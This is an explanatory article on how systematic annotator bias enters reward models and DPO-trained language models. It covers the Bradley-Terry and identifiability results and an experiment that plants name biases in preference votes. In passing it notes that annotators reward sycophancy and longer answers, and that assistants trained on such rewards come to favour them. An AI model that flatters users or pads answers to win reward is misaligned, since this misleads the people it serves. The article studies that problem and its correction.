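# How annotator bias passes from human labels into learned model representations

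## Labels, annotators and internal representations

Annotator bias is systematic error in the labels that people give to training data. Developers pay people to compare chat assistants' answers or mark objects in images, then train models to match those judgments. If the judgments are consistently wrong in some way, a model can learn the error along with the task, depending on the kind of error and the kind of label. It is harder to measure what changes inside the model when this happens than to test whether the model has learned the error.

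When two answers to the same question are equally accurate and clear, an annotator might pick the longer one most of the time. Another annotator might mark the centre of the pupil in thousands of photographs of faces, with clicks that land on average half a pixel too far left.

A network that fits the second annotator's clicks closely will also place its points half a pixel too far left. It is less obvious what a model learns from the first annotator, because the labels record only which answer the annotator chose, not whether length affected the choice. If the annotator keeps choosing long answers, one way for the model to fit the labels is to score answers higher for being long. If long answers also tend to be better, the labels alone do not show whether the annotator chose them for their length or their quality.

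An annotator, then, is a person whose judgments serve as training labels, whether a paid worker or a user who votes between two chatbot replies. Random error is labeling error with no pattern, and it averages out as labels accumulate. Shared bias is a systematic error that the annotators of a dataset have in common, so that averaging their labels keeps it. Individual bias is the part of one annotator's systematic error that differs from the shared bias. For clicks, these add up:

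click = true position + shared bias + individual bias + random error

If the random errors have a standard deviation of two pixels, averaging 400 independent clicks on one point reduces the random error to about a tenth of a pixel but leaves a shared bias of half a pixel unchanged. Individual biases also cancel across a large pool if everyone contributes about equally, but often they don't. *Data Bias Management* (Demartini, Roitero and Mizzaro, 2023) points out that in paid crowdsourcing very few people commonly supply most of the labels. One prolific annotator's quirks can then remain after averaging almost as if everyone shared them.

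Shared bias is also hard to see from the labels themselves. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) split labeling error into item difficulty, annotators' stable tendencies and momentary noise. They applied this to 500 sentence pairs, for which four annotators had each judged whether one sentence followed from the other, and found variation from all three sources, most of it from the items. But their main model counts a label as wrong only when it departs from the consensus, so it misses any mistake that all four annotators make. High agreement between annotators does not rule out shared bias, because shared bias itself raises agreement.

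### Where systematic errors come from

Some causes of annotator bias are familiar from the psychology of judgment. *Blind Spots and Biases* (Gautam and Srinath, 2024), a position paper without data of its own, mentions anchoring, in which annotators give too much weight to information they see early, and priming, in which the wording of the instructions skews their answers. It also lists distraction and lack of interest, along with unfamiliarity with how other social groups talk, which can lead annotators to mistake harmless banter for hate speech.

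Annotators' politics and stereotypes measurably affect their labels. In one experiment that Demartini and colleagues describe, annotators who voted Republican rated statements by Republican politicians as more truthful than Democratic annotators did, and the pattern reversed for Democratic politicians. In another, annotators based in the United States labeled videos of people washing their hands. They described videos from Africa more negatively than videos from Asia, and richer households more positively. Averaging labels across a politically balanced pool partly cancels the political leanings but does not remove a stereotype that the whole pool shares.

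Fatigue can cause either random or systematic error. Chew and colleagues classify it as momentary noise, which is right if tired annotators simply make more slips. But if tiredness makes most annotators do the same thing, such as picking the longer answer without reading either, it creates a shared bias. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that psychological strain may have a similar effect, with annotators who work under the same distressing conditions all drifting toward answers that offer immediate emotional validation. They give a plan for testing this hypothesis but have not measured the effect.

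The annotation tool can also bias labels. Software that rounds every click down to a whole pixel moves points left by half a pixel on average, regardless of who clicks. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare chatbots, suggests that faster replies may seem more reliable and that some users may vote without reading both answers carefully. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on preference training, that the effects of small interface changes are not well studied.

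Annotators repeatedly favor certain attributes, meaning properties of an item such as its length or formatting. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites several preference datasets in which annotators tended to choose the longer response, and evidence that annotators reward sycophancy, meaning answers that agree with what the user already believes.

### Bias relative to what

Calling a tendency an error assumes that there was a correct answer. When an annotator marks the pupil in a photograph, the correct answer is the pupil's actual position. Whether a long or a short answer is the right choice depends on why the annotator was asked to choose.

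*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators can play in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods for training language models on people's judgments of their outputs. Under "extension", annotators try to judge as the system's designers would. Under "evidence", they give the designers new information about the world. Under "authority", they have independent standing to decide how the system should behave. Coyne argues that annotators could gain this standing by being a random or representative sample of the public, if the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions.

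Suppose a whole pool of annotators likes long answers. If their job is to extend the judgment of designers who want brevity, this preference is an error, and the designers can overrule it. It is also an error if the annotators are giving evidence about whether a medication dose is correct, because length has no bearing on the dose. But Coyne's evidence role also includes evidence about what a community believes or prefers. If the question is what people like, and the annotators represent those people, their shared preference for length is part of the answer. If the annotators hold authority, the preference may be legitimate, and a developer who "corrects" it is overriding the people whose decision it was.

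Developers have been inconsistent about which role they intend. Coyne reads OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early assistant trained this way, as using the extension role, because the researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and screened out annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time, though not as a hard rule. He reads Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant as using the evidence role, because it mostly let annotators interpret those two words. The same tilt toward length could count as a defect in one dataset and be much harder to classify in the other. Coyne leaves open how far this confusion causes known faults such as sycophancy.

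Even with an agreed target, a preference for length can be partly justified. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators compared outputs that the researchers had built to differ in quality. Always picking the longer output would have identified the better one in 99.3% of comparisons, while the annotators identified it in 66.9%. The researchers later had 12 returning annotators judge pairs again with the lengths reversed, but acknowledge that this still cannot isolate length bias, because a longer text may contain more useful analysis. An experimenter can avoid this problem by planting a known error in the labels, which fixes the correct answer in advance, but this is not possible when auditing existing data.

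### How labels train a model

The two kinds of label that matter most here are preference judgments and placed points. A preference judgment records which of two items the annotator prefers. A placed point is a position the annotator marks, such as an object's centre or the corner of an eye, and the model learns to reproduce it. Annotators also give class labels, which assign an item to one of several categories, such as toxic or harmless. A network learns from these to output a probability for each category. Ratings put a single item on a scale, often from 1 to 5, and a network can learn to predict the number.

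Preference judgments need an extra assumption before they can train anything, because no annotator supplies a score. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a reward r and takes the probability that an annotator prefers item A to item B to be

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The log-odds of preferring A equal the difference between the two rewards, so equal rewards give a probability of one half, and adding the same constant to every reward leaves the probability unchanged. The lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists reasons to treat the single score as an approximation: preferences drift during labeling, depend on framing, and can be cyclic for complicated items, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

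A reward model is a network that learns such scores from preference judgments. As Lambert sets out, it scores the chosen and the rejected response to the same prompt, and training minimises

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

which falls as the chosen response pulls ahead. The loss has no place for the reason behind a choice. Anything that reliably goes with being chosen can earn reward, and how strongly the annotator felt usually drops out as well, since developers tend to reduce graded answers ("much better", "slightly better") to a plain win or loss.

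A small shift in the judgments therefore produces a definite gap in reward. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider two responses that would split the votes evenly, except that some systematic influence moves the split to 53 against 47. A reward model that fits this split exactly gives the favoured response an advantage of log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. That is small for one pair, but if the influence is a preference for length, the same advantage can recur whenever a longer answer is compared with a shorter one. Developers then typically train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, so the advantage affects what the assistant writes.

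Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It starts from a reference model, usually the language model as it stood before preference training, and trains a copy of it, the policy. For a response y to a prompt x, the policy has the implicit reward

β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where π is the probability that the policy gives to the response, π₀ is the probability under the reference model, and β sets how strongly training discourages the policy from moving away from the reference. DPO puts this quantity into the same loss. If annotators favour long answers, training can make those answers more probable directly, and there is no separate scoring model for anyone to inspect.

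When annotators mark points on an image, the network needs no hidden score. In the simplest design, it outputs the point's horizontal and vertical coordinates, and training reduces the squared distance between them and the annotator's click. With many clicks for similar images, the network minimises this error by outputting their average position, which includes any bias the annotators share. Other networks output a heatmap, a grid laid over the image with a value in each cell. The training target is a small bump centred on the click, so a click half a pixel too far left moves the whole bump half a pixel left. The network learns to reproduce these bumps, and software takes the peak or weighted centre of the output bump as the predicted point.

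### Representation and readout

A neural network has hidden layers between its input and output. Each layer turns what it receives into a new list of numbers, called activations. The pattern of activations that encodes an input in a hidden layer is the representation of that input. The readout is the final computation that turns a representation into an output or score. In the usual reward model, as Lambert describes it, the language model's last hidden layer produces a vector h, and the readout is just a linear head that multiplies h by learned weights w to get a single score, w · h.

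A preference for length can enter the score in at least two ways. The vector h may already contain information about the answer's length, and training may give that information a positive weight in w, leaving the representation unchanged. Alternatively, w may stay fixed while the hidden layers change, so that the h vectors for long answers become more similar to those for good answers. Both routes can produce the same scores. For any invertible matrix A, replacing h with Ah and adjusting w to compensate leaves every score unchanged, so scores alone cannot determine the representation.

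A network can learn to misplace the pupil without any change to its hidden layers. If the last layer adds a constant to the horizontal coordinate, lowering that constant by half a pixel reproduces the annotator's error on every photograph. If annotators instead click too far left only on faces turned to one side, the network needs some information about head pose to copy the error, though it may well have that information already.

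A biased output does not show whether training changed the representation or only the readout. The standard test of outputs uses counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of an item that differ in only one attribute, such as an answer with and without padding. If the padded version scores higher, researchers can conclude that the model rewards padding, but not where in the network this happens. If they freeze the hidden layers and train only the readout, any new bias must be in the readout. Otherwise, they have to examine the activations.

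A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to test whether they carry a given piece of information. If a probe can tell long answers from short ones, the layer encodes length. This is weak evidence of annotator bias, because the language model may have encoded length before it was trained on annotators' labels, and the readout that produces the score may ignore it. Stronger evidence comes from comparing a model trained on biased labels with one trained on clean labels, or from altering the activations and checking whether the score changes.

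A probe can detect only the attributes a researcher chooses to look for, while a sparse autoencoder can reveal attributes that nobody suspected. A sparse autoencoder is a network that reconstructs each vector as a combination of a few features from a much larger learned set. People can interpret many of these features by reading the items that activate them most, but the names they give the features are guesses, and the reconstruction loses some of the original vector's information.

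If the bias is confined to the final readout layer, retraining that layer on corrected labels could be enough to remove it. If the hidden layers have changed, any other system that reuses them may have the same bias, even if its new readout is trained on accurate labels.

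## Which labeling errors a model can absorb, in theory

A network can learn an annotator's error only if something in its input predicts that error. If every annotator clicks three pixels too far right, the network can learn the error because it is the same on every image. But if one annotator clicks too far right, another clicks too far left, and each labels a random share of the images, nothing in an image reveals who labeled it. The network then learns a compromise between the two, determined by the loss, the quantity that training reduces.

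### Points and class labels

Suppose many annotators mark the same point and the network must give a single answer c. Training with squared error minimises the average of (c − y)² over their labels y. The slope of this average is 2(c − m), where m is the mean label, so the minimum is at c = m. A network with enough capacity and data learns a separate mean for each kind of image it can tell apart.

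Suppose three annotators click on a point whose true horizontal position is 100 pixels. They share a shift of +3 pixels, their individual shifts are −1, 0 and +1, and each click also has a random error with a standard deviation of two pixels. In the long run their clicks average 102, 103 and 104, so the mean label tends to 103 if they contribute equally. Increasing the number of clicks from 12 to 1,200 reduces the standard error of the mean from about 0.6 pixels to about 0.06, but the mean's typical distance from the true position only falls from 3.06 pixels to 3.00.

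If the annotator with the +1 shift supplies 80% of the clicks and the other two supply 10% each, the individual shifts no longer cancel and the mean moves to 103.7. If that annotator labels all the night-time photographs and the other two split the daytime ones, darkness predicts who did the labeling, so the network can learn the individual biases and output 104 at night and 102.5 by day.

Under absolute error, training minimises the average of |c − y|. Moving c slightly to the right brings it closer to every label on its right and further from every label on its left, so the average is lowest at the median, where half the labels lie on each side. In the example the median is also 103, but the two losses give different results when a minority makes a large mistake. If 10% of the clicks land a further 50 pixels to the right because someone marked the wrong eye, the mean rises to 108, while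 the median moves only to about 103.3. Absolute error therefore limits the effect of large mistakes by a few annotators, but it gives no protection against a shift that most annotators share.

For class labels, the usual loss is cross-entropy, −Σ q log p, where q is the share of annotators who choose each class and p is the probability the network gives it. The loss is lowest when p equals q for every class. If 70% of annotators call a harmless joke toxic, the network learns to give the toxic label a probability of 0.7, and recruiting more annotators from the same pool only makes that figure more precise.

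Random slips in toxicity labels don't cancel the way missed clicks do. A click can miss to the left or to the right, but a slip on a harmless item can only label it toxic. If 10% of labels flip at random, an item that nobody considers toxic gets a toxic label 10% of the time, and one that 70% of annotators consider toxic gets one 66% of the time. As long as fewer than half the labels flip, random flips in a two-class task pull every probability toward one half without changing which class is more likely.

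### Votes between two items

The Bradley-Terry loss is cross-entropy applied to votes, so a reward model with enough data fits the share of votes each item wins. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) describe an annotator by a distribution p\* over possible items, which records how strongly the annotator favours each one. They assume that the annotator picks A over B with probability p\*(A) / (p\*(A) + p\*(B)), and show that if every pair has some chance of appearing, the loss is lowest when e^reward is proportional to p\*. In a simulation, they drew 32,768 pairs of numbers between −10 and 10 and had an artificial annotator with two favourite regions choose between the numbers in each pair. The trained reward network recovered both regions.

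Any bias that tilts the annotator's choices is part of p\*, and so becomes part of the reward.

To separate quality from bias on paper, write r for the quality of an answer and a for an attribute, with a = 1 for a long answer and a = 0 for a short one. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, assume that annotator k perceives the reward r + θ_k·a, where θ_k is that annotator's bias. The annotator then prefers A to B with probability

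σ(r(A) − r(B) + θ_k [a(A) − a(B)]).

If A is long, B is short and they are equally good, only θ_k remains. A bias of 1 gives σ(1) ≈ 0.73, so the long answer wins 73% of the votes. A reward model with no term for annotators' bias fits that vote share by giving length itself a reward of 1. It will then give the same score to a long answer and a short one that is better by one unit of log-odds, although the same annotators would prefer the better answer 73% of the time if both were short.

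Pooling votes from annotators with different biases can produce a bias smaller than their average. Suppose one annotator has a length bias of 2 in log-odds and another has none, for an average of 1. When two answers are equally good, the first annotator picks the longer one 88% of the time and the second 50%. Together they pick it 69% of the time, which is a log-odds of only 0.80. The pooled bias is smaller because σ flattens as it approaches 0 or 1, so a strong bias adds fewer votes than its size in log-odds suggests. The more the annotators disagree, the more the pooled bias shrinks. Biases of 3 and −1 also average 1, but their pooled votes give log-odds of 0.45.

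The pooled votes also stop following the Bradley-Terry model. If the two annotators with biases of 2 and 0 judge pairs in which the long answer is better or worse, the apparent length bias changes with the gap in quality:

| Quality advantage of the long answer | Share of votes it wins | Log-odds of winning | Apparent length bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 31% | −0.80 | 1.20 |
| 0 | 69% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
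| +2 | 93% | 2.61 | 0.61 |

No single reward for length fits all three rows, so a reward model that treats length as a fixed bonus will learn a bonus somewhere between these values, depending on which pairs the dataset contains.

Dumoulin and colleagues call this kind of mismatch annotator misspecification, meaning that the model makes a wrong assumption about how the annotators chose. In their toy example, one annotator loves iced coffee and the other loves hot coffee, and nobody records who cast which vote. A model that assumes a single annotator learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither likes.

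They found the same thing with text. They trained one language model on sentences of up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) and another on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens, and used the two as artificial annotators. A third model, trained on an even mixture of their votes, wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator did. When a single annotator favored both short and long sentences over medium ones, the trained model correctly learned to write short and long ones. Combining annotators with opposite biases can therefore give a model a preference that none of them had. In the coffee example, the researchers separated the two annotators without knowing which of them had cast each vote, but the same method failed on the text.

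An annotator's apparent preferences also depend on the rule assumed to link preferences to choices. Almost any language model assigns a long sentence a lower probability than a short one, because each extra word multiplies the probability by a number below 1. When Dumoulin and colleagues applied the plain choice rule to the model trained on long sentences, the model appeared to prefer short sentences to long ones about 97% of the time. After they corrected the rule for length, the figure fell to about 5%.

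### What the votes leave open

If developers know who cast each vote, they can estimate a separate bias for each annotator, but Ferrara and colleagues prove that the votes determine only the differences between these biases. Suppose that two answers differ only in length, that the model being trained gives the long one an extra reward of b, and that annotator k has a bias of θ_k toward long answers. The log-odds that annotator k picks the long answer are then b + θ_k. The votes determine this sum for every annotator, and subtracting one annotator's sum from another's cancels b and leaves the difference between their biases. The votes don't determine how much of each sum is b and how much is θ_k.

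Suppose the reward for length plus each annotator's bias comes to 2, 1 and 0 for three annotators. The reward could be 0, with biases of 2, 1 and 0, or 1, with biases of 1, 0 and −1. It could also be 2, with biases of 0, −1 and −2, which would make the first annotator fair and the other two biased against long answers. All three possibilities predict the same votes. Adding any constant to the reward for an attribute and subtracting it from every annotator's bias leaves the predictions unchanged, so the mean bias can't be determined from the votes, however many there are.

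The theorem requires a connected pool of annotators. Two annotators are linked if they have both judged the same pair in which only one answer has the attribute, and chains of these links must connect all the annotators. If one team judges only English answers and another only French ones, the votes determine the differences in bias within each team but not between the teams. If an annotator has never compared a long answer with a short one, their votes can't be used to estimate their length bias. If an annotator always picks the long answer, the estimate of their length bias grows without limit. Assigning pairs to annotators at random usually avoids the first two problems.

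Someone also has to declare the attribute and define how to compute it, which can be awkward. For their length analysis, Ferrara and colleagues counted an answer as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other answer. If they had counted the longer answer in every pair as long, 99.5% of the comparisons in their dataset would have differed in the attribute, leaving almost none for measuring quality separately. The model can still absorb a bias toward any undeclared attribute.

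A second result is that a trained policy can express the annotators' mean bias but not each annotator's deviation from it. The policy receives a prompt and produces an answer, with no information about who voted. Its implicit reward can include the mean bias multiplied by the attribute, because both are the same for every annotator. It cannot include the individual deviations, because one function of prompt and answer could equal all of them only if they were the same number, and since they sum to zero, that number would be zero. Ferrara and colleagues add that this result describes what the policy could express, and that training might still store the shared part of the bias elsewhere if the method provides a separate place for it.

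This result assumes that the policy can't tell who the annotators are, but prompts can reveal this. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a case in which users write their own prompts and then judge the replies. Medical experts ask about specialist topics and like answers full of jargon, while other users ask simpler questions and prefer plain language. A reward model can then learn to favour jargon whenever a question sounds specialist, so a patient who asks such a question gets an answer suited to a doctor. The experts' taste is only an individual bias in the pool as a whole, but the policy can express it because the topic predicts who is judging, just as lighting would if one annotator labelled all the night-time photographs.

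Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also set out conditions under which votes reveal how much each answer's features affect people's choices. No unrecorded factor may influence both which texts people see and how they judge them, and every relevant combination of features must have some chance of appearing. If complete answers are almost never short, for instance, distinguishing a preference for completeness from a preference for length takes a great deal of data, and if the two always go together, no amount is enough. A dataset that meets these conditions can establish that making an answer longer wins it more votes, but not whether the annotators were right to care about length, so the mean bias remains as undetermined as before.

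### Preferences and irrationality

The undetermined mean is one case of a much broader problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain a person's behaviour with a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. They show that even perfect knowledge of the behaviour is not enough to identify the reward, because for any reward function, some planner produces the same behaviour. The simplest proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs what the person does.

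Scientists often choose between competing explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and argue that preferring the simplest explanation is not enough to infer what a person wants. Some absurd explanations are very short, such as that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way, or that their only goal is to do exactly what they do. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite that takes only two extra minus signs to write, in which the person wants the reverse of everything and plans as badly as possible. For example, an annotator who keeps choosing long answers might like them, or might hate them and reliably choose against their own wishes.

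A machine that acts on its conclusion risks a large shortfall. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to note that, whatever the machine does, some reward function that fits the behaviour would make its shortfall at least half the worst possible shortfall.

They also conjecture, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones. They point to how much detail a full account of human biases needs, and to how widely people and cultures differ over what counts as irrational. This conjecture is open to challenge. If behaviour arises from something like wants and biases, then describing those might be the shortest way to describe the behaviour, however long the description is. The same style of argument would also count against finding laws of physics, since "whatever happened, happened" fits every observation. But even if this challenge succeeds, simplicity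 doesn't rule out the mirror image, because it is about as long as the explanation it mirrors.

A reward model can predict annotators' votes without separating what they want from their biases. Developers need that separation when they train an assistant to maximize the reward, because they are then treating the reward as a measure of what people want.

Every practical method therefore adds assumptions. Ferrara and colleagues assume that annotators usually favour better answers but also give a fixed bonus to answers with a declared attribute. This assumption rules out the mirror image and nearly every other alternative, leaving one unknown number per attribute. They propose either keeping the rate at which the reference model already produces the attribute or choosing a target rate. They call this choice normative, because no votes can determine it.

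In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data instead of specifying it. They simulated people moving through a small grid of rewards and hazards. Some gave in to nearby temptations, some misjudged risks and some looked only a few steps ahead. The researchers assumed that each person planned the same way across similar tasks. That assumption alone does not rule out the mirror image, so they added either the assumption that people are close to optimal or a set of tasks whose rewards the learner already knew. Learning a person's bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the gain was small compared with the accuracy lost by replacing an exact planner with a neural network.

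As a counterpart to tasks with known rewards, a developer can give annotators pairs of answers that experts have already judged equal in quality but that differ in length. Any consistent preference then measures the bias directly. Ferrara and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, collecting a small set of votes from annotators whom the developer knows to be unbiased. The developer could set θ_k to zero for those annotators and use their votes to estimate the attribute's true value. Both approaches depend on someone deciding in advance which items or people to trust.

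A bias can even help reveal what a person values, if the developer knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person near a dangerous hole, with a larger reward on one side of it. A rational person avoids the hole whichever side has the larger reward, so an observer can't tell which side the person prefers. An over-optimistic person risks the hole to reach the larger reward, which reveals the preference.

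### Two routes into the hidden layers

Some of these points about scores and votes also apply to the last hidden layer of a standard reward model, because the score is w · h, where w is the readout weights and h is the layer's activations. For a counterfactual pair, let d be the activations for the long version minus those for the short one. The reward model's length bias on that pair is w · d. If the bias is not zero, d is not zero either, so the last layer must distinguish the two versions. If the model favours the long version in every pair, projecting the activations onto w is enough to tell which version is which.

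That guarantee covers only comparisons within a pair. Across unrelated answers, w · h also varies with quality, possibly much more than with length, so it could be a poor way to tell long answers from short ones. A probe trained on length might do better by using another direction.

Preference training can produce this bias by putting more weight on a length feature (a direction in the activations that varies with length) learned in pretraining, or by building a new one. It probably reweights existing features for length and formatting, since a language model needs some record of both to predict how a text continues. An attribute that rarely helps predict text, such as a quirk in how one annotation tool displays answers, might need a new feature.

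The equations suggest that reweighting comes first. For each vote, the gradient for the readout weights, w, is proportional to the difference between the activations of the chosen and rejected answers, while the gradient for those activations is proportional to w. Developers often start with a new readout whose weights are close to zero, so the hidden layers receive almost no gradient at first. The small weights don't shrink the readout's own gradient. As w grows, the hidden layers start to change as well.

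To separate the routes, researchers need the same counterfactual pairs run through the model before and after preference training. If d₀ and d₁ are the activation differences before and after, and w is the trained readout, the final bias splits into two parts:

w · d₁ = w · d₀ + w · (d₁ − d₀).

The total bias has two parts. The first is the bias that appears when researchers attach the trained readout to the original hidden layers, and the second comes from changes in the hidden layers. If the total is 1.0 and the transplanted readout gives 0.9, reweighting a feature from pretraining accounts for most of the bias. If the transplant gives 0.1, most of the bias comes from changes in the hidden layers.

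Even so, training may have changed the hidden layers by strengthening an existing length direction, or by turning it toward the direction that the readout already used for quality, rather than by creating a new feature. A linear probe on the original model can help distinguish these cases. If it detects length before preference training, pretraining supplied the feature. If it fails on every layer of the original model but succeeds after training, a new feature is the better explanation, although a linear probe can miss information that the original model stored nonlinearly. Researchers also need a second model trained on votes without the length bias. If length becomes just as easy to detect in that model, the feature came from ordinary preference training rather than the annotators' bias.

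This algebra does not apply directly to DPO, which has no single readout for the whole answer. DPO's implicit reward sums log-probabilities over all the tokens, each with its own activations, so researchers would have to track the attribute's effect on many next-token predictions.

### Consistent errors early, random errors late

A network with millions of weights can also fit random errors by memorising individual examples, but it usually does so later than it learns a shared bias, because a shared bias pushes the same weight in the same direction across many examples. With 10,000 votes between equally good answers of different lengths, a shared bias of 1 would lead about 7,300 votes to push the weight on length up and 2,700 to push it down, a net push of about 4,600 votes. If the votes were coin flips, the net push would typically be about 100 votes in either direction. To fit the coin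 flips one by one, the network has to learn a distinctive detail of each pair, and each detail gets a push from only one example.

In a linear model trained with squared error, uncorrelated features and small training steps, the weight on a feature grows from zero toward its final value in proportion to 1 − e^(−λt), where t is training time and λ is the feature's variance across the data. If differences in length have four times the variance of differences in correctness (λ = 4 against λ = 1), and the annotators' votes imply the same final weight for both, then at t = 0.5 the model has learned 86% of the length bias but only 39% of the effect of correctness. A model can therefore learn a consistent annotator error about a conspicuous attribute before it learns the quality annotators were asked to judge.

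*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2017) found that standard networks could fit every label in a training set of images even when the class labels were completely random, which showed that the networks had enough capacity to memorize wrong labels. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) tracked training when only some of the labels were random. Accuracy on correctly labeled test images first rose, as the networks learned patterns common to many images, and then fell as they memorized the wrong labels.

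*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues, 2020) proved that linear classifiers with many input features go through the same two phases, so depth is not the cause. But *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) used wrong labels from web searches instead of random draws, and found that networks did not always learn the correct patterns first. An image that a search engine returns by mistake often has something in common with the right ones. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) collected new human labels for a standard image dataset and found that people's errors depended on what was in each image, unlike the random flips in most earlier experiments.

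Common defences against bad labels rely on this order of learning, so they work badly against shared bias. Stopping training early keeps the network from memorising random errors, but by then it may already have learned to favour length. Other methods discard the examples that the network fits worst early in training, assuming their labels are wrong. Among the 10,000 votes in the example, these would tend to be the 2,700 votes for the shorter answer. Discarding them would remove evidence against the bias, and the remaining votes would make the annotators look more biased than they were.

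## Experiments that plant a known bias in preference labels

To measure how much annotator bias a model has absorbed, researchers need to know how biased the annotators were, and they can't fully determine that from real people's votes. With simulated annotators, they can decide how strongly each one favours an attribute, generate the votes, train a model on them, and compare the model's preference with the one they planted. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that reward models will absorb any influence that keeps pushing votes in one direction, and planting a bias tests this directly.

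### Signed answers

Ferrara and colleagues built their test from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which each prompt has two responses that GPT-4 scored from 1 to 10. They added signatures to most of the responses, using 89 first names from earlier studies of discrimination and stereotypes. Each name is coded by both gender (woman or man) and race (black or white). They call the resulting dataset Signed-UltraFeedback and stress that it tracks how a marker in text passes through training, not how prejudiced people are.

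Of the 7,177 pairs, 2,887 have different responses with the same name or no name, so only quality can affect the vote. Another 1,462 are counterfactual pairs, which show the same response under two names that differ in a single attribute, so only bias can affect the vote. In the other 2,828, both the responses and the names differ.

Sixty simulated annotators supplied four votes per pair. They voted by the Bradley-Terry formula, with half the GPT-4 score as a response's quality and an added bias θ_k that was set separately for each attribute. A bias of 1 therefore has the same effect as a two-point difference in GPT-4 score.

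The annotators are divided into three classes of twenty. The average planted biases of the three classes are 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0 for woman-coded names, and 2.5, −0.5 and 1.0 for black-coded names, with individual annotators varying around these averages. Both sets have a mean of 1.0, but the classes have similar biases on woman-coded names, while on black-coded names two classes favour them and one is biased against them.

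Ferrara and colleagues also made sure the bias could enter only through the votes. Before preference training, they took the responses that most annotators had chosen, replaced the signatures with random names, and fine-tuned each model on the results. The smaller reference model then signed with each group of names about equally often.

### How far DPO moved the signatures

They ran DPO on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters (0.5B) and a Llama model with 8 billion (8B), both small by current standards. They gave each model 300 new prompts that asked for a signed answer, and summed the probability it assigned to each group's names at the start of the signature. The table also includes a corrected form of DPO, described below, that uses one bias parameter per attribute for the whole pool.

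| Model | Names | Reference | DPO | Corrected DPO | Share of shift removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Woman-coded | 0.498 | 0.964 | 0.549 | 89% |
| 0.5B | Black-coded | 0.517 | 0.991 | 0.608 | 81% |
| 8B | Woman-coded | 0.465 | 0.967 | 0.492 | 95% |
| 8B | Black-coded | 0.521 | 0.986 | 0.555 | 93% |

A third model, Mistral-7B, reached 0.99 on both attributes under DPO.

These shifts are much larger than the tilt in the votes. When the responses were identical, the woman-coded name won with log-odds of 0.95, or about 72% of the time, yet the trained 0.5B model chose woman-coded names 96% of the time. DPO's implicit reward is β times the change in log-odds. With β at 0.1, an implicit reward of only about 0.33 was enough to raise the model's share of woman-coded names from 49.8% to 96.4%, a change of about 3.3 in log-odds. By this rough measure, the model's learned preference was about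 a third as strong as the annotators'.

The same arithmetic gives an implicit reward of about 0.46 for black-coded names, although the votes leaned toward them less, with log-odds of 0.70 between identical responses. The size of a shift in outputs is therefore a poor guide to the size of the bias in the votes. Most black-coded names take two or three tokens, while nearly all white-coded ones take one, which may have made the probability of black-coded names easier to shift.

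Counting the names in generated answers would have been misleading. The 0.5B reference model gave black-coded names about half the probability, but 79% of its signed answers used a black-coded name. Many of these names begin with the same few tokens, such as "La", and the sampling method discards the less likely first tokens. Three names, Latisha, Latonya and Latoya, made up 87% of the signatures after DPO. When Ferrara and colleagues randomly reassigned names to groups 1,000 times, shifts as large as the one in the sampled answers were common, so the samples alone could not have shown a bias toward black-coded names as a group.

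### Giving the bias its own parameter

Their correction, bias-adjusted DPO (BA-DPO), adds the annotator's bias to the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(u + θ_k [a(chosen) − a(rejected)]),

where u is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and a is 1 for a response with the attribute and 0 for one without. Training adjusts θ_k along with the policy. When training ends, the policy writes answers without the bias term. Setting every θ_k to zero gives ordinary DPO.

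The new term changes how much each vote moves the policy. Suppose u is zero, two responses differ only in their signatures, and the woman-coded one wins 73% of the votes. In ordinary DPO, every vote has a weight of 0.5, so the majority moves the policy toward woman-coded names. Once the bias parameter reaches 1, each vote for the woman-coded name has a weight of σ(−1), or 0.27, and each vote against it has a weight of σ(1), or 0.73. The 73% of votes weighted at 0.27 cancel the 27% weighted at 0.73, so the policy does not move. Votes between responses with matching names keep their usual weight, so the policy can still learn about quality.

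In the experiment, BA-DPO removed 81 to 95% of the shift. A separate reward model rated BA-DPO's answers, with signatures removed, about as highly as answers from ordinary DPO. The BA-DPO policies also stayed closer to the reference model than the ordinary DPO policies did.

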